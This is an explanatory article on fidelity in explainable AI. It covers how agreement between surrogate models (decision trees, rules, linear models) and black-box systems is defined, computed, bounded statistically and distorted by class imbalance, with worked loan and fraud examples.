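# Fidelity: measuring how well an explanation model mimics a black-box system

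## What is an explanation model, and what does its fidelity measure?

An explanation model is a simple, readable model built to reproduce the outputs of a black box, a system whose workings are hidden or too complex to follow. Researchers can still give the black box an input and see what it outputs. The explanation model's fidelity is the degree to which its outputs agree with the black box's outputs on a stated set of inputs. Both terms belong to explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that tries to make automated decisions understandable to people. Much of the literature calls the explanation model a surrogate or a proxy.

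Credit scoring is a common example of a black box. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of 500,000 consumer records in which the scores from the three big US credit bureaus differed by at least fifty points for 29% of consumers. A difference that large can cost a borrower tens of thousands of dollars over the life of a mortgage, and the borrower cannot see what causes the gap.

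Suppose that a lender uses a model of this sort. It takes in two hundred facts about an applicant and returns "approve" or "refuse". An analyst who cannot read the model can still run applications through it, collect the answers, and look for a short series of questions that leads to the same answers. She might end up with this decision tree:

1. Has the applicant missed a payment in the past year? If yes, refuse.
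2. If not, are the applicant's debts below 40% of income? If yes, approve.
3. If not, has the applicant held the same job for five years? If yes, approve.
4. If not, refuse.

The tree's four lines are unlikely to capture everything the lender's model does with two hundred facts. For some applicants, the tree will return "refuse" where the model returns "approve", or the reverse. Fidelity measures how often their outputs match.

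The tree is an explanation model because the analyst fitted it to the decisions of the lender's model. She could instead have fitted a tree of the same shape to records of who repaid their loans. Guidotti and colleagues call the first task reverse engineering, which starts from a black box's decisions, and the second the design of a transparent model, which starts from the data. A tree fitted to repayment records might well be a good replacement for the lender's model, but it would not explain that model.

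### Forms and scope

Guidotti and colleagues list decision trees, rules and linear models as the forms that the field generally accepts as readable. In a tree, each path from the top question to a final answer is an if-then rule, and exactly one path applies to any input. In an unordered set of rules, two rules can apply to the same input and give opposite answers, so many methods put the rules in order and use the first one that matches. A reader can then interpret the fifth rule only after checking that the four above it do not apply. A linear model gives each input feature a weight, whose sign shows the direction in which the feature pushes the output and whose size shows how strongly.

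The analyst's tree is a global explanation model, since it covers every applicant. A local explanation model covers only inputs near the case being explained. To explain a single refusal, the analyst could make many copies of that application with small changes to details such as income and debt, then fit a small linear model to the lender's decisions on those copies. LIME (2016) builds local explanation models in this way. The weights may describe the lender's model well around this applicant and badly around another. Global models run a different risk, which *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes as smoothing away distinct regimes. If the lender's model applies a separate standard to self-employed applicants, a short tree fitted to everybody may blend the two standards into one that fits neither group. Fidelity is averaged over the whole population of inputs for a global model and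 over a neighbourhood for a local one.

### Three comparisons, one of which is fidelity

Fidelity is calculated like accuracy, except that it compares the explanation model's predictions with the black box's outputs instead of with recorded outcomes, so newcomers often confuse the two. Suppose the lender has records of 1,000 loans that it made before it bought its model, so it knows who repaid. The literature calls this recorded outcome the human label or the true label. The analyst runs all 1,000 applications through the lender's model and through her tree, treating "approve" as a prediction of repayment and "refuse" as a prediction of default. Both are right on 780 loans, only the lender's model is right on 70, only the tree is right on 30, and both are wrong on 120.

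| What is compared | With what | Score | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | Human labels | 85% | Accuracy of the black box |
| Explanation model | Human labels | 81% | Accuracy of the explanation model |
| Explanation model | Black-box labels | 90% | Fidelity |

The 120 shared mistakes lower the accuracy of both models but raise the tree's fidelity. Fidelity measures only how often the two models give the same answer, and with only two possible answers, they must agree whenever both are wrong. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) explains that fidelity measures alignment to a learned model, not to the signal in the data.

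Fidelity can't be calculated from the two accuracy scores alone. With accuracies of 85% and 81%, it could be anywhere from 66%, if the two models never err on the same loan, to 96%, if the tree also gets wrong every loan that the lender's model gets wrong.

Such gaps occur in practice. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) extracted rule sets from Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, two language models that screen text for harmful content. The rules rely on concepts that suggest harm, such as a request to make a weapon, and concepts that suggest the opposite, such as a video-game setting. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the rules for Granite Guardian matched the dataset's labels only one percentage point less often than Granite Guardian did, but the two agreed on just 83% of the texts. The rules for LlamaGuard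 matched the labels six points more often than LlamaGuard did, but they describe LlamaGuard poorly, agreeing with it on only 57% of the texts.

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, showed why fidelity and accuracy must sometimes conflict. If the lender's model is wrong about a loan, the tree loses accuracy by giving the same answer and loses fidelity by giving the right one. A tree with perfect fidelity repeats all of the black box's errors, so it has exactly the same accuracy. Zhou advised deciding what the extracted rules are for. Someone who wants a readable and accurate predictor should ignore fidelity, while someone who wants to understand the original network should ignore accuracy. The latter should even be suspicious of rules that are more accurate than the network, since such rules cannot show how it works.

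### The definition and its origin

Guidotti and colleagues define fidelity as the extent to which a model can accurately imitate a black-box predictor. They measure it with the accuracy score, the F1 score (which combines, for one class, how many of the model's positive calls are correct and how many of the positive cases it finds) or a similar statistic, with the black box as the oracle. An oracle, in this usage, is a source whose answers count as correct for the purpose of scoring, whether or not they are true. If *b* is the black box, *c* the explanation model, and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ the test inputs, the accuracy version is

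$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\,[\,c(x_i)=b(x_i)\,]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 when the two outputs match and 0 when they do not. Put the human label *y*ᵢ in place of *b*(*x*ᵢ) and the formula gives the accuracy of the explanation model.

The score covers a finite sample because it is usually impossible to be certain that the two models agree on every possible input. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes an exception from 2020, when Vidal and Schiffer showed that software can convert a random forest, a model in which many trees vote, into a single tree that behaves identically. But the smallest such tree may be too large to read. Vidal and Schiffer also showed that checking whether a given tree behaves identically to a given forest is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently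 in every case. Most explanation models therefore only approximate the black-box system.

The term comes from research on rule extraction, the attempt to turn trained neural networks into readable rules. Zhou traces that work to the late 1980s, when Stephen Gallant wrote a routine for extracting logical rules from a simple network. Early reports did not always compare the rules with the network case by case. The first result listed in Towell and Shavlik's *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993) is that the rules "closely reproduce the accuracy of the network". This compares only accuracy scores, and two models can have equal scores while making errors on different cases.

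By the middle of the decade, fidelity had a name and a formula. A 1995 survey by Andrews and colleagues proposed four criteria for extracted rules: fidelity, accuracy, consistency across training runs, and comprehensibility. In 2004, Zhou called this the field's prevailing framework. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN algorithm extracts a decision tree by querying a network. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, they defined fidelity as the percentage of test examples that the tree and network classify the same way, and reported it alongside the accuracy of each. On heart-disease records, the network was right 84.5% of the time and the tree 81.8%, and the two agreed on 94.1% of cases. On a set of DNA sequences, by contrast, the tree matched the true labels (87.6%) more often than it matched the network (85.7%). In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural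 Networks*, Craven (1996) then made fidelity one of four requirements for any extraction method, along with comprehensibility, scalability and generality.

### Why fidelity became the main measure

Much of fidelity's appeal is that it is practical to measure. A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so there is no human label for those applicants and no way to compute accuracy on them. But the lender's model can quickly label any application, even an invented one, so an analyst can still measure fidelity. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) points out that measuring agreement requires the black box's predictions but no access to its internals.

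Other ways of evaluating an explanation are also harder than comparing outputs. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, treats tests with people as the gold standard for whether an explanation helps anyone. But such tests take time and money, and people's ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and their cultural background. Checking an explanation against the black box's real reasoning is difficult because that reasoning is seldom known. Anyone can collect outputs, and a program can compare them without human help.

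Researchers can also train for fidelity directly. The 2026 survey of combinatorial optimisation writes the general recipe as

$$\min_{g}\; L(g,h)+\lambda R(g)$$

Here *h* is the black box and *g* ranges over the permitted explanation models, for example all trees up to a certain depth. *L* measures disagreement between the two, *R* measures complexity, and λ sets how much agreement the builder will give up for a simpler model. Training therefore minimises the same quantity that the evaluation reports. Dembinsky and colleagues see a danger of circularity in this and cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. Scoring on fresh examples guards against a tree that has merely memorised its training cases, but not against one that has learned to match the black box's outputs in an unrelated way.

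### How widely researchers use it, and under what names

Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that propose a way of scoring explanations automatically, and sorted the proposals into 41 groups. Eighteen groups target fidelity directly and three more do so in part, which is more than for any other quality of an explanation. But the reviewers use "fidelity" broadly, to cover any test of whether an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning, including tests of heatmaps and highlighted words, which are not models. One of the 41 groups, which they call "output faithfulness", measures agreement between the outputs of an explanation model and a black box. It contains 34 publications from 1995 to 2024, against a median of five per group. They are listed on the review's companion website, run by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. The reviewers counted only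 papers that introduced a measure or a variant of one, so the number that use it must be larger.

According to the same review, authors often use "fidelity", "faithfulness" and "truthfulness" interchangeably. Gajcin and colleagues do so explicitly, heading their definition "Fidelity (Faithfulness)". *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) likewise ranks explanation models of medical risk calculators by how "faithful" they are, meaning how closely their numerical outputs track those of the calculators.

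For other authors, fidelity also requires the explanation model to rely on the same input features as the black box, so that it shows why an applicant was refused as well as whether they were. Agreement on outputs does not guarantee this, as *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found for language models that stand in for other language models. Dembinsky and colleagues list this stronger property separately, as "internal faithfulness", and found three publications that propose a way to measure it.

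## How is fidelity computed when the black box supplies the labels?

Measuring fidelity takes the same four steps for almost any black box. In the lender's case, the analyst would:

1. Set aside a sample of applications as a test set.
2. Run them through the lender's model and record each answer as that application's black-box label.
3. Fit the tree to other applications, which the lender's model has also labelled.
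4. Run the test applications through the tree and count how often its answers match the black-box labels.

This is the usual way to train and test a classifier, except that the labels come from the black box. Methods differ mostly in step 3. *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors* (Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl, 2022) fits a decision tree to the black box's own training inputs, using the black box's predictions as labels instead of the recorded outcomes, and calls this pedagogical rule extraction. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) calls it oracle coaching. That paper compares twelve ways of turning a random forest into a readable model, nine of which are fitted to the forest's predictions. The other three reuse parts of the forest's trees, and one of them, inTrees, takes its rules' predictions from the recorded outcomes. Its fidelity is still its agreement with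 the forest, even though it isn't built to match the forest's predictions.

### Why the test inputs must be new

Measuring fidelity requires a separate test set because a tree can memorise coincidences in its training data. This is true even though black-box labels are easy to obtain and, if the black box always gives the same answer to the same input, contain no random errors for the tree to memorise. For example, if the training data include six applicants from one small town, all refused by the lender's model because of their debts, a tree could match all six answers by splitting on whether the applicant lives in that town. It would then wrongly predict a refusal for the town's next applicant without debts.

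Johansson and colleagues measured the size of this effect by training neural networks on 25 public datasets and extracting decision trees from them. Each leaf, or endpoint, of a tree has an estimated fidelity, which is the share of its training cases that the network labeled the same way as the leaf. On average, these estimates were six percentage points higher than the trees' fidelity on new cases, which averaged 88.3%. The gap reached 19 points on a set of 208 sonar readings with about sixty features, where the tree and network agreed on 71.5% of new cases.

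The black box can label fresh applications at once, so the analyst can collect a new test set. But she must not use it to fit the tree or to choose between trees. If she scores fifty trees on the same test set and reports the highest score, that score is partly luck. Craven reserved a tenth of the training data for choosing a tree's size, then measured fidelity on test cases he had not used for fitting or for choosing the size. The score can also depend on which inputs are tested, and he wanted real test cases so that each kind of input would count as often as it occurs in practice.

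### Scores for yes-or-no answers

Suppose that the test set contains 1,000 recent applications. The lender's model and the tree both refuse 350 of them and both approve 570. The lender's model alone refuses 50, and the tree alone refuses 30. A table of these four counts is a confusion matrix:

| | Tree refuses | Tree approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's model refuses | 350 | 50 | 400 |
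| Lender's model approves | 30 | 570 | 600 |
| Total | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

The agreement rate, which is the accuracy version of fidelity, is (350 + 570) / 1,000 = 0.92.

Other common scores concern one class at a time. For refusals, precision is the share of the tree's refusals that the lender's model also refused, and recall is the share of the lender's model's refusals that the tree reproduced:

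$$\text{precision}=\frac{350}{350+30}=0.921 \qquad \text{recall}=\frac{350}{350+50}=0.875$$

Textbooks call the 30 cases false positives and the 50 false negatives. Here "false" means only that the tree's prediction differs from that of the lender's model, and some of those 30 applicants might well have defaulted. Recall is the more worrying of the two scores for someone using the tree to learn when the lender refuses people, because the tree misses one refusal in eight.

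The F1 score combines precision and recall through their harmonic mean:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\times 350}{2\times 350+30+50}=0.897$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. With a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.55, but F1 is 0.18. Swapping the roles of the tree and the lender's model exchanges precision and recall, so F1, like the agreement rate, is the same whichever model is the reference.

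The F1 formula doesn't use the 570 shared approvals. The analyst could just as well calculate F1 for approvals, which gives 2 × 570 / (2 × 570 + 30 + 50) = 0.934. A statement that the tree has "an F1 of 0.93" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the class. Macro-averaged F1 avoids the choice by taking the unweighted average of the class scores, which gives (0.897 + 0.934) / 2 = 0.916. The scores are close here because both classes are common, but they can differ widely when one class is rare.

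An analyst cannot tell from any of these scores which applicants the tree gets wrong. To address this, Johansson and colleagues report fidelity separately for each leaf. They hold back a third of the training data and use it to correct each leaf's estimate, which cut the average error from six points to less than one. In one test, they extracted a tree from a neural network that predicts whether a molecule will block an enzyme that helps break down drugs. In one leaf, which covered a large group of molecules, the corrected estimate of how often the tree matched the network was between 96% and 100%. In another, it was between 45% and 66%, little better than guessing. A chemist could rely on the first leaf as a description of the network and disregard the second.

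### Scores for numerical outputs

Many black boxes output a number, which their users turn into a decision by applying a threshold. Suppose that the lender's model estimates each applicant's probability of default and refuses anyone above 0.5. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 then both become "refuse", although the first applicant was a borderline case and the second a near-certain refusal. If the tree also outputs probabilities, comparing only the labels can mislead in both directions:

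| Lender's model | Tree | Labels | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.99 | Match | 0.2304 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | Differ | 0.0004 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | Match | 0.0004 |

The agreement rate counts the top row as a success and the middle row as a failure, even though the gap between the two probabilities is 24 times as large in the top row.

The mean squared error keeps this information. If *f*(*x*) is the black box's output for an input and *g*(*x*) the explanation model's, then over *n* test inputs

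$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(g(x_i)-f(x_i)\bigr)^2$$

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* calls this quantity a fidelity loss, since a lower value means better agreement. Squaring makes one large gap count for more than several small ones. The square root of the MSE is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the outputs. For example, an MSE of 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.1.

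R-squared compares the squared error with the spread of the black box's own outputs around their mean, *f̄*:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i \bigl(g(x_i)-f(x_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i \bigl(f(x_i)-\bar f\,\bigr)^2}$$

R-squared is 1 when the explanation model matches the black box perfectly. It is 0 when the explanation model gives the black box's average output for every input, and below 0 when the model does worse than that. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses R-squared for local explanation models, computed on slightly altered copies of the case to be explained. Eshbaugh uses it to measure how well a linear model can reproduce a neural network that predicts numbers.

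R-squared measures error relative to the variance of the black box's outputs, so the same errors can produce very different scores. With an MSE of 0.01, R-squared is 0.9 if the outputs have a variance of 0.1, but only 0.5 if their variance is 0.02. A tree might therefore score well on a mixed group of applicants and badly on a group of similar ones, even if its errors are the same size in both. Reporting an error in the original units next to R-squared helps readers tell whether a low score comes from large errors or from outputs that vary little.

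Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, report both R-squared and the mean gap between predictions. They had the language model GPT-6 Astra write formulas that imitate 32 models of the risk of death or disability after a stroke. GPT-6 Astra could only send invented patients to each model and read the predictions. On the records of 7,686 patients who entered the trial after those in the training data, the formulas reached a mean R-squared of 0.976, against 0.959 for a conventional statistical fit. The mean gap was 0.126 in log-odds, the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*) for a predicted risk *p*. A gap of that size would move a risk of 50% to about 53%. Neural networks were the hardest to imitate. Their R-squared was still 0.941, but the mean gap of 0.269 would move a risk of 50% to almost 57%.

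Some other formulas suit probabilities poorly. Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, divide each gap between the two models' outputs by the larger output, average the results and subtract the average from 1. This is sensible for house prices, because an error of a thousand dollars matters more on a cheap house. But for a probability of default, the formula weights the difference between 0.01 and 0.02 about fifty times as heavily as the difference between 0.98 and 0.99.

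### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN (1995) is the historical model for this procedure. One reading Craven gave of the name is "Trees parroting networks". Because the algorithm only queries the neural network, it works on other kinds of black box too.

An ordinary tree-building algorithm finds the question that best separates the classes, splits the training cases by their answers, and repeats the process in each branch. The data soon run thin. After five rounds of even splits, 300 cases leave about nine in each branch, too few for a sound choice of the next question. TREPAN gets around this by querying the network for more labels wherever it needs them:

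1. It replaces the human labels of the training cases with the network's answers, and starts with a tree that is a single leaf.
2. It picks the leaf where a further question could add most to fidelity.
3. If fewer than 1,000 cases reach that leaf, it invents more. It draws a value for each feature at random, following the pattern of values in the training data, and keeps to values that would lead down the tree to that leaf. The network labels the new cases.
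4. It chooses a question that separates the network's labels well, and splits the leaf in two.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has no leaf left to split or the tree reaches a size limit.

For step 2, TREPAN gives each leaf *n* the score

$$\text{reach}(n)\times\bigl(1-\text{fidelity}(n)\bigr)$$

where reach is the estimated share of all inputs that end up in the leaf. Suppose that 40% of applications reach one leaf, where the tree agrees with the network 90% of the time, and 10% reach another, where they agree half the time. The scores are 0.04 and 0.05, so TREPAN splits the smaller leaf first. Each score is the share of all applications on which the tree currently disagrees with the network in that leaf, and so the most that further questions there could gain.

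TREPAN's questions can be more complex than those in the lender's tree. It allows "m-of-n" tests, such as whether at least two of these three statements are true: the applicant missed a payment, has debts above 40% of income, and has held the current job for less than five years. One test can replace several ordinary questions, though it takes longer to read. TREPAN makes a leaf final at 95% confidence that the network gives the same label to at least 95% of the inputs that reach that leaf. This takes 52 cases in a row with the same label, according to the formula in Craven's thesis.

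Craven and Shavlik tested the algorithm on four datasets, with a limit of 15 questions per tree. On three of them they used ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data is the test set once and the other nine tenths are used for training. They split the largest dataset into four parts instead of ten. The table gives averages over these runs.

| Dataset | Cases | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Questions in tree |
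|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Gene promoters in DNA | 468 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 20,000 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Votes in US Congress | 435 | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

The trees were also more accurate than those that the standard algorithm C4.5 learned directly from the human labels. The advantage ranged from about one point on protein-coding DNA to eleven on heart disease. Johansson and colleagues suggest that such results occur because a well-trained network smooths out irregularities in the data, so its answers can be easier to learn from than the original records.

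In his thesis, Craven tested how much the invented cases contribute by running TREPAN on six datasets with and without them. Without them, fidelity was clearly lower on three datasets, and on two of those it often fell as the tree grew, a sign that the larger trees were overfitting. But on a set of telephone faults, fidelity was higher without the invented cases (over 95%, compared with 89.3% with them), because the cases TREPAN invented combined feature values that do not occur together in practice.

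Craven also applied TREPAN to two networks with numerical outputs, and both cases show what reducing numbers to labels can hide. One network predicted daily changes in the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. Craven kept only the direction of each prediction, up or down, and the tree agreed with the network on about 80% of days. Yet trading on the tree's predictions would have produced almost the same profits and losses as trading on the network's predictions. Most of the network's predictions were close to zero, where a tiny difference can change "up" to "down", and the tree did better on the large movements that mattered to a trader.

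The other network controlled lifts in a simulated ten-storey building by estimating the value of stopping at a floor and of continuing past it. The tree chose the same action in 89% to 92% of situations, depending on the traffic. Nearly all the disagreements occurred when the network's two estimates were about equal. Craven suggested adding a third label, "either", for such cases.

### How many queries are enough?

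The agreement rate on a test set is an estimate, because the test set is only a sample. It estimates the probability that the two models agree on an input drawn at random from a stated distribution, which Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) call probabilistic fidelity in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far the estimate is likely to be from this true value. If *F* is the true agreement rate and *F̂* the rate on *n* independently drawn test cases, then for any margin *t*

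$$P\bigl(|\hat F-F|\ge t\bigr)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for *n* gives *n* = ln(40) / (2*t*²). A margin of three percentage points requires about 2,050 cases. A margin of one point requires about 18,450, because dividing the margin by three multiplies the number of cases by nine. The formula doesn't depend on the number of features or possible inputs, so 2,050 test cases give the same margin for a black box with ten features as for one with ten thousand.

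With 1,000 applications, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 4.3 points, so the analyst can be 95% confident that the true agreement rate lies between 87.7% and 96.3%. This margin is wide because the inequality holds for every possible agreement rate. The usual approximation for an observed rate of 92% gives a margin of only 1.7 points. Recall is less certain, with a Hoeffding margin of 6.8 points, because it depends only on the 400 applications that the lender's model refused.

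By the same formula, a single test set of 303 cases, the size of the heart-disease data, would give a margin of nearly eight points. Small differences between published fidelity scores on datasets this size therefore mean little.

### Trees with a guarantee

Hoeffding's inequality in this form applies to a tree that the analyst chose before looking at the test set. She can't use it on her training cases, because she chose the tree to match them. The "probably approximately correct" (PAC) framework, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, can give a guarantee based on the training cases by allowing for every tree she might have chosen.

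The argument is short. Take a bad tree, one that disagrees with the black box on more than a share *ε* of inputs. The chance that it nevertheless matches the black box on *m* random inputs is at most (1 − *ε*)^*m*, which is no more than *e*^(−*εm*). If the set *H* of permitted trees has |*H*| members, the chance that any bad tree among them passes is at most |*H*| times as large. To keep that chance below *δ*, the analyst needs

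$$m\ge\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H|+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

training queries. Any permitted tree that matches all of them then has a fidelity of at least 1 − *ε*, with probability at least 1 − *δ*.

Ozaki and colleagues applied this framework to four language models, two versions each of BERT and RoBERTa, which can fill in a blank in a sentence. Each test sentence left a person's pronoun blank and gave their period of birth, birthplace and occupation. Five periods, nine places and eight occupations made 360 possible sentences. The black-box label was the pronoun the model filled in, "she" or "he", and the trees could split on 22 yes-or-no features, such as whether the person is a nurse. The researchers aimed for a fidelity of at least 80% with 90% confidence.

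The number of queries needed depends on the number of permitted trees. Counting the possible shapes, questions and answers directly gives about 80 queries for trees with three questions and about 455 for trees with eighteen, which is more than the number of sentences that exist. Ozaki and colleagues put the number of trees with *n* questions at *n*²², which is too high for small trees and too low for large ones. With their estimate, the standard bound gives 133 queries for three questions and 330 for eighteen.

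Since there were only 360 sentences, the researchers could also label them all and calculate each tree's exact fidelity. These are the average results for trees with a limit of ten questions, extracted from 409 random queries:

| Language model | Disagreement on training queries | Disagreement on all 360 sentences | Exact fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 2.0% | 5.6% | 94.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 1.3% | 2.7% | 97.3% |
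| BERT-base | 2.2% | 4.0% | 96.0% |
| BERT-large | 0.2% | 0.9% | 99.1% |

All four results are far above the guaranteed 80%, as expected from a worst-case bound. Disagreement was about two to four times as high on the full set as on the training queries, even though the labels contained no noise and the training queries covered much of the full set. The trees split mainly on occupation. Their most common rule assigned "she" to nurses, and others assigned "he" to industrialists, footballers and boxers.

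Most of these trees missed a few of their training cases, but the standard bound applies only to trees that miss none. Ozaki and colleagues extend the bound to such trees, but their proof is flawed because one step requires *ε* to be at least *ε*⁰, which is 1. For the ten-question trees in the table, a textbook bound on binomial probabilities shows that 409 queries are still enough if a tree misses at most ten of them.

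A more serious limitation is the assumption that some permitted tree matches the black box exactly. A large enough tree can always do so on 360 possible inputs by giving each sentence its own path. But there is no reason to expect an exact match from a tree limited to ten questions, especially when the black box is a lender's model with two hundred features. The standard bound holds without the assumption, but it applies only to trees that match the black box on every training query, and there may be no such tree.

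The analyst can drop the assumption by applying Hoeffding's inequality to all permitted trees at once, but this takes many more queries. For ten-question trees over 22 yes-or-no features, she would need about 29,000 training queries to be 95% confident that, for every tree, agreement on those queries is within three percentage points of the true rate. Testing one finished tree to the same precision takes 2,050 fresh cases, regardless of how she found the tree or whether a perfect one exists.

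## How do rare classes and balanced datasets change the score?

In the loan example, the lender's model refused 40% of applicants, and the agreement rate and F1 scores were all near 0.9. These scores can differ widely when a black box rarely gives one of its answers.

Suppose that the lender has a second black box, which flags applications for possible fraud. It flags 2% of them. The analyst fits a short tree to its decisions. The tree catches 90% of the applications that the black box flags and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, where "wrongly" again means only that the black box did not flag them. On 10,000 recent applications, the counts are:

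| | Tree flags | Tree does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box flags | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Black box does not flag | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The analyst's tree has an agreement rate of (180 + 9,310) / 10,000 = 0.949. A constant model, which is a tree with no questions that outputs "don't flag" for every application, scores higher. It agrees with the black box on all 9,800 unflagged applications, so its agreement rate is 0.98, even though it contains no information about what makes the black box flag anyone.

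F1 for the flagged class correctly ranks the tree above the constant model. The constant model never flags anything correctly, so its F1 is 0. The tree has a recall of 0.9, but its precision is only 180 / 670 = 0.269, so its F1 is 0.414. Almost three in four of the tree's flags are on applications that the black box would not flag. If an analyst used the tree to tell applicants what triggers a fraud check, most of the applications that fit the description would not trigger one.

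Switching from the constant model to the tree adds 180 agreements, from the tree's correct flags, and removes 490, from its false alarms. The tree would therefore have the higher agreement rate only if more than half of its flags were correct, that is, if its precision were above 0.5.

### How the class share sets precision

Let π be the share of cases that the black box flags, *r* the tree's recall and *a* its false-alarm rate, the share of unflagged cases that it wrongly flags. The tree's correct flags make up π*r* of all cases and its false alarms (1 − π)*a*, so

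$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)a}\qquad F_1=\frac{2\pi r}{\pi(1+r)+(1-\pi)a}$$

The number of correct flags per false alarm is easier to interpret:

$$\frac{\pi r}{(1-\pi)a}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{r}{a}$$

The ratio *r*/*a* describes the tree and is 0.9 / 0.05 = 18 here. The other ratio, of flagged to unflagged cases, comes from the data. If the black box flags half of all cases, that ratio is 1, and the tree raises 18 correct flags for every false alarm. If the black box flags 2%, the ratio is 1/49, and the tree raises about one correct flag for every three false alarms. The next table shows results for the same tree on four populations, with recall and the false-alarm rate held fixed.

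| Share that the black box flags | Agreement of the tree | Agreement of the constant model | Precision of the tree | F1 of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.925 | 0.500 | 0.947 | 0.923 |
| 10% | 0.945 | 0.900 | 0.667 | 0.766 |
| 2% | 0.949 | 0.980 | 0.269 | 0.414 |
| 0.1% | 0.950 | 0.999 | 0.018 | 0.035 |

As flags become rarer, the agreement rate rises slightly while F1 falls sharply. Once the black box flags fewer than about 5.3% of cases, the constant model has a higher agreement rate than the explanation model. Two published F1 scores are therefore hard to compare without the class shares.

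The table also shows that F1 is a strict test for a rare class. When the black box flags 2% of cases, the tree would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.2% to reach a precision of 0.9.

### What a balanced test set reveals and hides

The analyst could test the tree on a balanced set of 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged applications instead of on ordinary applications. Since the black box labels applications at no cost, she can run about 50,000 through it to find enough flagged ones. The tree catches 900 of the flagged applications and wrongly flags 50 of the others. Its precision is now 900 / 950 = 0.947 and its F1 is 0.923, more than double the earlier 0.414, although the tree is unchanged.

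Balancing the dataset exposes the constant model, whose agreement rate falls from 0.98 to 0.5, the same as random guessing. It also allows a more precise estimate of recall, which depends only on the flagged cases, by including more of them. Increasing their number from 200 to 1,000 reduces the Hoeffding margin on recall from nearly ten percentage points to just over four.

Balancing hides false alarms. In the balanced set, 1 in 19 of the tree's flags is wrong, while among real applications nearly 3 in 4 are. The figure of 0.947 is correct for a population in which the black box flags half of the applicants, which is not the population the lender has.

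Balanced accuracy, a common score for uneven data, has the same strength and weakness as a balanced test set. It averages the tree's success rates on flagged and unflagged cases, here (0.90 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.925, whatever the class share. This is also the expected agreement rate on a balanced test set, so reporting balanced accuracy on natural data is in effect the same as balancing the data.

She can undo the balancing if she knows the share of flagged cases among real applications. Flagged cases make up half of the test set but 2% of real applications, so each should count as 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04 of a case. Each unflagged case should count as 0.98 / 0.5 = 1.96. With these weights, the 900 correct flags count as 36, the 100 misses as 4, and the 50 false alarms as 98. Precision is 36 / 134 = 0.269 and F1 is 0.414, as before.

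Each unflagged case now weighs 49 times as much as a flagged one, so small errors in the false-alarm rate greatly affect the precision. A rate of 5% measured on 1,000 cases has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, which puts the precision anywhere between 0.22 and 0.33. An analyst who cares about precision should test on far more unflagged cases than flagged ones, even if she doesn't keep the natural proportions.

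### Balancing the training set

Balancing the test set changes only the score. Balancing the training set changes the tree.

An ordinary decision tree gives each leaf the majority label of the training cases that reach it. Suppose that the black box flags 2% of all applications but 10% of those in one leaf. That leaf's label is "don't flag". If the analyst instead trains the tree on equal numbers of flagged and unflagged cases, each flagged case counts 49 times as much relative to an unflagged one. The leaf's ratio of flagged to unflagged cases rises from 1:9 to 49:9, so its label switches to "flag". On real applications, nine in ten of those flags would be false alarms. The same switch happens in every leaf where the black box flags between 2% and 50% of cases.

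There can still be good reasons to balance the training data. With only 2% of cases flagged, a short tree trained on natural data may have no leaf in which flagged cases are the majority, so it predicts "don't flag" everywhere. A tree trained on balanced data at least shows which applications are more likely than usual to be flagged. This helps readers who want to know what raises the risk of a flag, but it misleads them if they read the tree as a list of the black box's decisions. Balancing both the training and test sets is the worst combination, because the balanced test hides the false alarms that the balanced training created.

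### Balancing by the wrong label

So far we have assumed that the analyst balances the dataset by black-box label. Many public datasets instead have equal numbers of examples per human label, and this difference matters for fidelity.

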